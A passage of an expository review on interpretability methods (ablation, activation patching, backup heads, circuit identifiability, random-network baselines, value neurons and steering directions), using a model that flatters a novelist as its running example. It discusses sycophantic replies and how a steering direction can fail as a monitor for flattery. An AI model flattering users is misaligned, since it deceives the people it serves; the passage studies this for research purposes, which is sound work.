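The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task the circuit is tested on. In a search for values, this raises the same problem as patching between matched prompts. If the researcher takes her replacement activations from conversations in which the model is also candid, whatever makes it candid stays in place outside the circuit, and the forty parts could score 95 percent without including it. She also needs replacements from conversations in which the woman's hopes lead the model to flatter her.

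Miller and colleagues advise researchers to match the ablation to the claim, for example by ablating connections if the circuit consists of connections, and to examine the worst cases as well as the average. Asiaee recommends stating which prompts and which interventions a score averages over, and giving a confidence interval. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound on the number of runs is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

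The researcher needs 738 runs to be within 0.05 of the true average with 95 percent confidence. This holds only if she fixes the number in advance, but Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid if she keeps checking the results and stops when she likes. On circuits for the indirect object task, these intervals showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. The intervals account for sampling error but don't show whether she chose a sensible ablation. If the honesty circuit scores 90 percent when the ablation uses average activations and 20 percent when it uses activations from flattering conversations, narrow intervals around both scores would not make the claim about the circuit reliable.

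### Activations the model never meets

An ablation can also lower the honesty score simply by damaging the model. Setting activations to zero or adding random noise can push them far outside their usual range, giving later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. Replacing activations with their average is safer, but the average can also be unusual. If a neuron's activation is +2 when the ending fails and −2 when it works, its average over equal numbers of each is 0, which may not occur for any real message.

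Replacing a component's activation with its activation from another real prompt ensures that the component takes a value that occurs naturally. The combination of activations across the model can still be one that never occurs. For example, one head might encode praise while the rest of the model encodes the information that the ending fails.

The researcher can check for damage by giving the ablated model tasks that don't involve honesty under pressure. Suppose that removing the forty parts lowers the honesty score *D*, the difference between the margins on the two prompts, from 4.0 to 0.5. If the model still writes fluently and answers a plain question about whether the woman's printer works, the result supports the claim that the circuit causes the behaviour. If it can't answer the printer question either, the researcher has probably removed something the model needs to read the message.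 She can also compare the result with the effect of removing forty random parts of similar size, because random heads have succeeded at steering sycophancy.

### Other layers can compensate

Removing a part may also change nothing even though the model was using it, because other parts can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter language model recalls facts, using 1,209 prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output from other prompts. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the right answer's score more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the answer's score.

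The researchers who found the indirect object circuit had seen similar backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary for this backup behaviour, because the model they studied was trained without it.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how this can mislead. Head A adds 2 to the margin of "Not yet", and a later head, B, depends on A. In one version, B is a backup that adds whatever A does not, and in the other, B erases whatever A has added.

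| | Backup: B = 2 − A | Erasure: B = −A |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Remove A and let B respond | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its normal value | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

If B is a backup for A, A produces the whole margin in a normal run, but removing A changes nothing because B takes over. Removing B alone changes nothing either, so a researcher who tests one head at a time would discard both. Removing A while holding B at its normal value lowers the margin by 2, which is A's direct effect. But A has the same direct effect in the erasure case, where it makes no difference to the reply. Removing both heads distinguishes the two cases, because the margin drops from 2 to 0 only if B is a backup.

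If removing a candidate leaves the honesty score at 4.0, the researcher should find out which later parts changed in response and remove those too before rejecting the candidate. If the score then collapses, the candidate and its backups belong in the circuit together. If it stays at 4.0 after she has removed every part that responded, she has good evidence against the candidate.

Newer work finds that later layers also partly undo what earlier layers add when nobody has removed anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, the additions of neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled what one layer added, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they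 removed it, the next layer sometimes added part of it back, mostly early in the network.

A layer can erase some of the directions it receives and amplify others. If a change Δ along some direction causes the next layer to add λΔ, the total change after that layer is (1 + λ)Δ. Among the strongest directions in a layer's output, Patrawala and colleagues found values of λ clustered near −1, which leaves almost nothing of the change, and near 0.5, which leaves about one and a half times the original. An honesty direction that a probe finds at layer 15 may therefore be gone at layer 16, so the researcher should check that it survives or that some component uses it before it disappears.

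They suggest that this correction may be one reason steering often needs very large changes, up to ten times a feature's highest natural activation in one earlier study, but they didn't test that explanation. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so the circuits that researchers have traced there may be simpler in this respect than those in newer models.

### A patch can open an unused pathway

Replacing an activation only along one direction seems more precise than replacing all of it. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest case is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

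$$h = (x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

A run with *x* = 1 gives *h* = (1, 0, 1), and a run with *x* = 5 gives *h* = (5, 0, 5). Patching the first run from the second, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, gives the activation (3, 2, 1) and the output 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for *x* = 5, but the patch produces it by using the variation in the first unit to activate the second, and leaves the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, unchanged.

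Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used an optimiser to find the direction in an MLP block that, when patched, best made the model act as if the two names had swapped places. They did the same for the residual stream, which earlier work had shown carries information about the order of the names. The percentages show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

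| Location | Best direction | The same direction without the part that the following weights ignore | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, where the "following weights" are those of the name mover heads, all three patches give consistent results. In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't reach the output by itself, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The optimiser could find a direction with a stronger effect even after the block's weights were replaced with random numbers.

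Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these results as ordinary facts about a network's geometry, because activations in any real network will vary along directions that the next weights map to zero. They also argue that the test would reject the third unit in the small network, even though everyone agrees that this unit is the right answer. The part of that unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

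However, that vector has a length below 1. If we first scale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch gives 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, because a network with only one output reads only one direction. We therefore can't use the small network to check whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In other work, they have seen rates around 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues instead measure the percentage of the model's preference that a patch removes, which can exaggerate the patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right one of two answers from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing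 that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may just make the model output the answer it was fitted to.

The result for the whole MLP activation seems to matter most, whatever the effect is called. If the block normally passed information about which name came first to later heads, swapping its whole activation should have moved the answer in the expected direction. Two parts of the block could each carry the information and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

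A researcher who optimises a direction until patching it changes the model's reply to a novelist from "Not yet" to "Yes, now" may have created a new route to flattery instead of finding one the model already uses. She should fit the direction on messages about novels and test it on messages about prognoses. She should also remove the part of the direction that the following weights map to zero, and try swapping the whole activation. If the effect survives all three tests, she has good evidence that the model uses the direction. If swapping the whole activation does nothing, she has probably created a new route, unless another part of the same component cancels the direction's effect.

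### An edit can work where nothing was stored

Similar reasoning applies to changes in the weights. Meng and colleagues' method ROME (2022) edits a fact by adding a simple term to one MLP block's output weights:

$$W' = W + ab^{\top}$$

The vector *b* measures how closely an activation matches the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and *a* pushes the output towards a new answer, such as Rome. Makelov and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues (2023) found that these edits work whether or not the fact is in the weights that the researchers change, so a successful edit does not show that the block stored the old fact.

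Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They showed that a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along one direction, and that such an intervention can create an effect in a layer that had none. Suppose layer 10 adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and layer 18 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 18 subtract 6 whenever the Eiffel Tower is mentioned will change the answer, even though layer 10 still holds the fact.

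A developer might stop a model from flattering people by editing layer 18. That alone wouldn't show that layer 18 had caused the flattery. The evidence would be stronger if patching had already shown that layer 18 contributed to it, and if the same kind of edit failed in layers that had contributed nothing. If the edit works equally well in those layers, its success doesn't help locate the cause of the flattery.

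### Steering a behaviour and explaining it

Steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but a causal account has to show that the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes. This distinction underlies the last two failures, and it is the most important one in a search for values.

Makelov and colleagues tested the effect of changing a direction in the residual stream, and also gathered good evidence that the model ordinarily uses it. Without intervention, activations along the direction clearly separated sentences with the two orders of names. The S-inhibition heads, which earlier work had identified as the source of this information, wrote to it. The name mover heads read from it, since it lay close to the direction to which their attention was most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

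For the novelist's model, the researcher would need to show that the reading along her honesty direction changes with the verdict or the pressure to flatter. Swapping only these natural differences in the reading between two runs should change the reply. Holding the reading at its average should make the model less responsive to the verdict, once she has dealt with any backup components. She should also be able to name which parts of the model write to the direction and which read from it.

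The researcher can also test whether the direction predicts behaviour she hasn't yet seen. Sharkey and colleagues count successful prediction, even on arbitrary inputs, as one mark of understanding a network. If the reading along the direction is low in some ordinary conversations about prognoses, the model should be less frank there. If the model is equally frank whatever the reading, the direction doesn't explain its honesty in those conversations, even if it works well for steering.

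A developer may still want a steering direction that the model doesn't normally use, because steering with it can make replies more honest. But she shouldn't rely on it as a monitor, because the model could begin to flatter people without any change in its activations along that direction.

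## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Even if the forty-part honesty circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, a colleague might find a different circuit in the same model that reproduces it equally well. The problem is then identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence is enough to single out one of the explanations researchers are considering.

### Two pathways to one answer

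*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. In the novelist's model, X might be whether the readers disliked the ending. A and B would be two heads that each carry this information to the end of the message, and an output of 1 would be the reply "Not yet".

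Each circuit in the table keeps the parts listed in its name and holds the others at 0. Outputs in bold differ from the full model's.

| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 1, A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No parts | 0 | **0** | **0** | **0** |

On ordinary inputs (the first two columns of outputs), {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves both {A} and {B}, which are the same size. Swapping the names of A and B leaves the model unchanged, so no preference for simplicity could favour one over the other.

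Intervening on A alone distinguishes the candidate circuits. If {B} were the complete circuit, setting A to 1 would have no effect, but the full model's output changes from 0 to 1. If {A} were the complete circuit, setting A to 0 would change the output to 0, but the output stays at 1. Only {A, B} is consistent with both results.

More generally, an explanation *e* has an average error over a set of questions about the model:

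$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s prediction for } q)\big]$$

Here μ is the mix of questions, including questions about interventions, and *D* measures the size of a mistake. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. When a perfect candidate exists, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect candidates but never enlarge it. In this example, though, we knew which questions to add. In a large network, two pathways may duplicate each other only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will tell them apart.

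### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a tiny network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

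One neuron can have several interpretations because its activation can take many values, and a researcher who treats it as a logic gate must choose which values count as 1 and which as 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the researcher counts anything above 0.3 as 1, and AND if she counts only values above 0.8. Similarly, a neuron in the novelist's model might detect any criticism or only unanimous criticism, depending on the threshold the researcher chooses.

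Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, from an algorithm to the neurons that implement it. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map these onto neurons that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

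These counts probably overstate how much the explanations differ, since many of the circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters. Training one network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. A language model does far more than four things, so there may be fewer ways to explain what its parts do. However, nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger networks.

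Results from pretrained models suggest that repeated searches can return different circuits for the same behaviour. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four automated search methods on the indirect object task, 30 times each with different random seeds and prompts. They required every circuit to have 963 edges, the same number as the published circuit. Each method returned 30 different circuits. Those from EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of each edge from gradients, gave the same answer as the full model 98 percent of the time on average, compared with 99 percent for the published circuit. The 30 circuits may share most of their edges, but a researcher who had run the search once would have published one of them as the circuit for the task.

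### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In causal abstraction, a researcher looks for an algorithm in a network's activations. She trains a reversible map φ that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which should represent a variable in the algorithm. In a study of honesty, the variable might be "the readers disliked the ending". She runs the model on one prompt, replaces those coordinates with their values from a second prompt, converts the result back into activations, and lets the model finish. The map's score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

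The result depends heavily on which maps she allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every output is reachable from every layer. An unrestricted map can then identify the exact input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and return an activation that makes the network produce that answer, so the fit can come from the map's computation rather than the network's.

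The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest it is often possible. They trained flexible, nonlinear maps to match language models with 31 to 410 million parameters to a simple algorithm for the indirect object task. On new examples, the maps scored 100 percent even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

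Restricting the search to linear maps therefore avoids this particular failure, and the work on honesty directions already makes that restriction. But it can miss a variable that the model doesn't represent linearly. The choice can also change where a variable seems to be. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps found the variables much less reliably in the third layer than in the first, while nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer. (Nonlinear maps didn't succeed at everything. On one other algorithm they scored about 50 percent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were too small.)

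If a researcher needs a nonlinear map to find honesty in a trained model, she should also train the same kind of map on a model with random weights. A score of 95 percent on the trained model is weak evidence that it represents honesty if the random model also reaches 95 percent.

### Choosing between circuits by their faithfulness

When several circuits are available, researchers usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues tested whether this picks the circuit that behaves most like the model. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the model less often on the new prompts.

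They used four tasks in pretrained models: the indirect object task, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation and completing acronyms. (For the year task, they counted correct answers instead of agreement.) They also used ten small models with known circuits. On the four pretrained tasks, they compared equally large circuits from 30 runs of each search method, replacing everything outside a circuit with activations from other prompts:

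| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss on the new prompts in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 percentage points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

These losses are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is about one answer, so many of these pairs were nearly tied and could easily have come out the other way. The two measures also differ, since a circuit can closely match the model's probabilities and still reverse a close decision.

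The losses were much larger when Geng and colleagues computed the faithfulness score by setting activations outside the circuit to zero. They made variants of the published circuits by replacing between one component and 75 percent of the components, with 30 random seeds for each amount. On the year task, the score misranked 53 percent of the pairs of variants, slightly worse than chance, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

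Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the replaced activations, which change the inputs to the parts the circuit keeps. They took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the model's original activations outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then got the higher score on both the original and the new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets of activations per pair and counted the pair as a success if any set worked, so the 96 percent partly reflects the number of attempts. Even so, restoring about 5 percent of the available groups of connections was enough in 60 cases.

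Agreement with the model's answers is a reasonable minimum test of which circuit is better, but it doesn't establish that a circuit is the true mechanism, because a circuit can produce the same answers in a different way. A researcher choosing between two honesty circuits should compare the circuits' replies on new conversations directly and distrust a ranking based on zero ablation.

### Random networks as a baseline

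In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

A network with random weights can serve as a control for an interpretability method. It has learned nothing, so if the method finds sentiment or honesty in it, the same finding in a trained network needs more support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test that runs the whole method on *B* randomised networks and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one.

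$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The test greatly weakened some standard results. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than guessing would. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised versions.

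The other layers may still contain such information. A review containing the word "dreadful" is easy to classify, and the word's vector can pass through random layers without losing that information. The comparison shows how much the trained layers add.

Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters, while randomising only the layers and keeping the trained word vectors tests what the layers contribute. In one test of the second kind, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation. That figure fell to about 38 percent after random layers, whereas the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones by the end of the network. The model therefore seems to compute something about location, although much of the apparent "map" was already in the word vectors.

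Beating a random network is only a minimum requirement for an honesty circuit, because a random network can't write a sentence. Shi and colleagues (2024) developed hypothesis tests for circuits, which Geng and colleagues describe as testing whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised there, and whether the circuit is minimal. In the two-pathway model, {A} preserves the behaviour and is minimal, but removing it from the full model changes nothing, so a localisation test based on removal would reject it. {A, B} would pass that test but could fail a minimality test that removes one part at a time from the circuit. Formal tests show where these criteria conflict, but researchers still have to decide what counts as one circuit.

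### Searching thousands of neurons

The salmon study also shows that running many tests can produce false positives. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 neurons for a link to honesty and accepts any result with *p* below 0.05. If 20 of the neurons are really linked to honesty and her test detects 80 percent of those, she will find 16. About 499 of the other 9,980 will pass by chance, so only about 3 percent of the neurons she accepts will have a real link to honesty.

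The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false find to at most 5 percent. However, she will miss more of the real neurons. With the formula above, she would also need 199,999 randomised runs for any neuron to reach a *p* that small.

She can test the search as a whole with less work by reusing the activations she has already recorded. She shuffles the labels "honest" and "dishonest" among her prompts 100 times and repeats the scan each time, keeping only the strongest correlation. If the best neuron under the real labels has a correlation of 0.5, and the best neuron in 3 of the 100 shuffled scans also reaches 0.5, then *p* = 4/101, or about 0.04. This *p*-value already accounts for her having picked the best of 10,000 neurons. Alternatively, she can pick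 the top 20 neurons on one set of prompts and test only those on new prompts, with a threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

Corrections also apply to confidence intervals. Asiaee recommends giving each of *K* candidates a share δ/*K* of the permitted error, so the simple bound on the number of runs becomes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

One component needed 738 runs for a margin of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 candidate components, each needs 2,580 runs. That is only about three and a half times as many per component, but the total is nearly 26 million runs, so it makes sense to shortlist candidates first.

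Researchers seldom fix all their tests in advance. When an honesty circuit fails with activations from flattering conversations, they naturally try more of those. This finds weaknesses faster but distorts the average. Asiaee's solution is to mix the original choice of interventions, Π, with a targeted one, $\tilde q$, and to weight the results:

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q,\qquad w = \frac{\Pi}{q} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

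Suppose flattering conversations supply 10 percent of the replacement activations in the original plan, and the circuit scores 0.2 with those and 0.95 with the rest. The true average is 0.875. If the researcher devotes 30 percent of the tests (α = 0.3) to extra flattering conversations, their share rises to 37 percent and the unweighted average drops to 0.67. Weighting each flattering case by 0.1/0.37 and each of the others by 0.9/0.63 brings the average back to 0.875. The confidence intervals stay valid even if she changes the targeted part as she learns more, as long as she chooses each intervention before seeing its result.

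Certifying a circuit's score makes the score trustworthy but doesn't show that the circuit is unique. On the indirect object task, Asiaee certified after 102 runs that a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 90 percent of the behaviour, and after 110 runs certified the same for a circuit of just three heads. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates how well a circuit recovers the behaviour and leaves open which circuit is the right one.

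### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should say openly what their causal claims depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask for five things: say whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if they failed. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

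- the circuit includes every pathway that matters;
- patching doesn't activate a pathway that is normally unused;
- the score measures the intended behaviour.

The first assumption fails for {A} in the two-pathway model, although {A} has a perfect faithfulness score. One assumption behind sparse autoencoders is that the dictionary contains the model's own features rather than one of many possible sets. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one for the same model. Whether an "honesty feature" appears could therefore depend on the size of the dictionary.

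Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on such assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, where no such section would appear. A separate check of ten papers included their main texts and also found no dedicated section, but six papers discussed some assumptions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to specify the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. They separate three levels of claim, using refusal as their example. The same levels apply to honesty:

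| Level | Claim about a direction | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | its reading predicts frank replies | whether the model uses it |
| Intervention | changing the reading makes replies franker on the tested prompts | whether it is the only mechanism, and whether it works on other prompts |
| Counterfactual | in this conversation, a higher reading would have turned "Yes, now" into "Not yet" | whether the same holds in any other conversation |

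Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without specially controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for one precisely specified change, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with that change and read the reply. Showing that the change affected only honesty is much harder.

Disclosure doesn't solve the identifiability problem, and authors could fill in such a section as a formality. It would still help a reader to know that researchers had found "three heads that are sufficient on these prompts" and hadn't looked for others.

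### When any of the accounts would do

Having several explanations of the same behaviour matters only if they differ on something that someone needs to know. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motion. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, a developer who only wants to predict the output of the two-pathway model can use {A}, {B} or {A, B}.

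A researcher who wants to remove a behaviour can't stop at the first circuit that explains it. Suppose circuits A and B each detect that a user is hoping for praise, and either is enough to produce flattery. If she finds only A and disables it, B will keep producing flattery. A monitor that tracks only A would work as long as both circuits respond in the same conversations, but if only B responds in medical conversations, the monitor would miss the flattery there.

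When several circuits explain the same behaviour, it is also harder to tell how many mechanisms a model has. The debate over shard theory depends partly on whether honesty comes from one mechanism or many, and finding one sufficient circuit doesn't settle that. If thirty runs produce thirty circuits, someone still has to check which parts the circuits share and what happens when those parts are removed. It would be safer to report all the circuits that fit, along with the parts that appear in every one.

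The most serious case is when two accounts attribute different values to the model. The novelist's model may reply "Not yet" because the ending fails, or because she would find out anyway once publishers started rejecting the book. Both accounts predict the same reply whenever the truth will come out, so a circuit that is faithful on those conversations could fit either. The accounts predict different replies if she plans to print a single copy for herself and never show it to anyone. The researcher should test that conversation, and then swap in the activations that carry the information about whether anyone else will read the book. If the reply changes from "Not yet" to "Yes, now", it would be wrong to call the circuit "honesty", however well it scored before.

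## Neurons and directions that shift the values a model expresses

Research on values is at an earlier stage than the work on indirect objects and years. Most studies have looked for neurons or directions that change how strongly a model expresses a value such as security or benevolence, and only some have checked whether those neurons or directions are necessary for the model to express it.

### Neurons that differ between opposed descriptions

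Su and colleagues based their method, ValueLocate, on the idea that most values have an opposite. They had GPT-4o write 640 short descriptions of people. Half describe someone who holds the values in one of Schwartz's four groups, and half describe someone who holds the opposite values. They then gave a model one of the descriptions and asked it to answer a question about an everyday dilemma as that person would.

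For each MLP neuron, they add up its activation over all the tokens of an input and count the neuron as active if the sum is above zero. If $p^+$ is the share of inputs with the value's description on which the neuron is active, and $p^-$ is the share with the reversed description, the neuron's score is

$$\delta = p^+ - p^-$$

A neuron is assigned to a value if its δ is at least 3 percentage points, and to the opposite value if its δ is −3 points or lower. For example, a hypothetical neuron that is active on 62 percent of inputs about adventurous people and 55 percent of inputs about cautious people has a δ of 7 points, so it is assigned to openness to change. The threshold was set at 3 points because text quality had levelled off there while the value scores were still fairly high. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4 percent of the 14,336 neurons in each layer passed, or at most 57 per layer.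 Most of those that passed were near the 15th layer.

To test the neurons, they changed each activation $m$ while the model answered questions:

$$m' = \begin{cases} m\,(1+\delta\gamma) & \text{if } \delta \ge 0.03\\ \min(0,m) & \text{if } \delta \le -0.03\\ m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With γ set to 2, the neuron in the example becomes 14 percent stronger. An opposing neuron loses all its positive activation, even if its δ is only −0.03. Much of the effect may therefore come from silencing the opposing neurons. Reversing the two conditions pushes the model away from the value.

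The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B on the judge's 1-to-5 scale. For each column, the baseline is the best of three existing methods for finding neurons.

| Group of values | Pushed up, ValueLocate | Pushed up, best baseline | Pushed down, ValueLocate | Pushed down, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 4.42 | 2.21 | 2.35 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
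| Conservation | 4.15 | 3.85 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

ValueLocate outperforms the baselines in every comparison here, but only slightly. On openness to change, it moves the score across a range of 2.47 points, compared with 2.07 for the best baseline, even though that baseline was designed to find the neurons behind particular tasks. If quite different ways of choosing neurons work nearly as well, the result is weak evidence that these are the neurons that matter, although the methods may have chosen many of the same neurons. The score tables leave out the unedited model, so they don't show how far the edits moved the score in each direction. However, editing 10 to 50 random neurons had no substantial effect, while editing the same number of value neurons moved the scores further as the number grew.

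Two pieces of evidence suggest that ValueLocate finds neurons for a value, not just neurons for following the description in the prompt. First, both sides of the contrast tell the model to "forget who you are and fully immerse yourself in the value described", so a neuron that responds only to being given a role should be equally active on both, giving a δ near zero. Second, the edited models seem to have answered the test questions without a description, and their answers still changed.

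A neuron that responds only to the wording of the description is harder to rule out. The activation sum covers the whole input, so a neuron that responds to words about travel and risk would get a high δ even if it didn't influence the answer to the dilemma. Su and colleagues kept the names of the values out of the descriptions, which removes the simplest version of this problem, but an adventurous person's description will still use different words from a cautious person's. Strengthening such a neuron could also make the model talk more about travel and risk, which could raise the judge's rating of how strongly the value was present in the text. Counting activations only on the answer's tokens would have been a better test of whether the neuron helps apply the value, and leaving out the description would have been better still.

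### Values with and without an instruction

Han and colleagues took 26,334 opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's values. The model answered each message once with no system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) and once with a system prompt that told it to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. For each of the ten values, the difference in mean activations between the two groups gave an intrinsic direction from the replies without a system prompt, and a prompted direction from the replies with one.

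The two directions for a value overlap, so they also tested each with the overlap removed. For the intrinsic direction, this means subtracting the part that lies along the prompted one:

$$v_{\text{int}\perp} = v_{\text{int}} - \frac{v_{\text{int}}\cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}{v_{\text{prompt}}\cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}\;v_{\text{prompt}}$$

The table shows how much each direction raised the target value's score in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the ten values.

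| Direction added | Questionnaire in English (6-point scale) | Questionnaire, average of five languages | Written answers in English (10-point scale) | Written answers, average of five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.74 | +1.03 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.57 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 | +0.52 |

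A gain of about 2 points on a six-point scale is large, but it is probably slightly overstated because the layer and steering strength were chosen using the same questionnaire. The directions came from English text but worked almost as well in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they can't consist only of English vocabulary.

On the English questionnaire, the prompted direction keeps 54 percent of its effect after the overlap between the two directions is subtracted, while the intrinsic direction keeps only 12 percent. The subtraction leaves both directions with the same fraction of their original length (the sine of the angle between them), so the difference must come from what the remaining parts do.

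The remainder of the prompted direction still favours the value's standard vocabulary. For achievement, steering with it typically produces words such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal", whereas the intrinsic remainder produces "provide", "consider" and "term". Questionnaire items describe a value almost outright, so steering towards its standard vocabulary could easily raise the ratings. The prompted remainder also includes the general tendency, described earlier, to comply with instructions, perhaps because the prompted replies that expressed a value were also the ones that obeyed an instruction.

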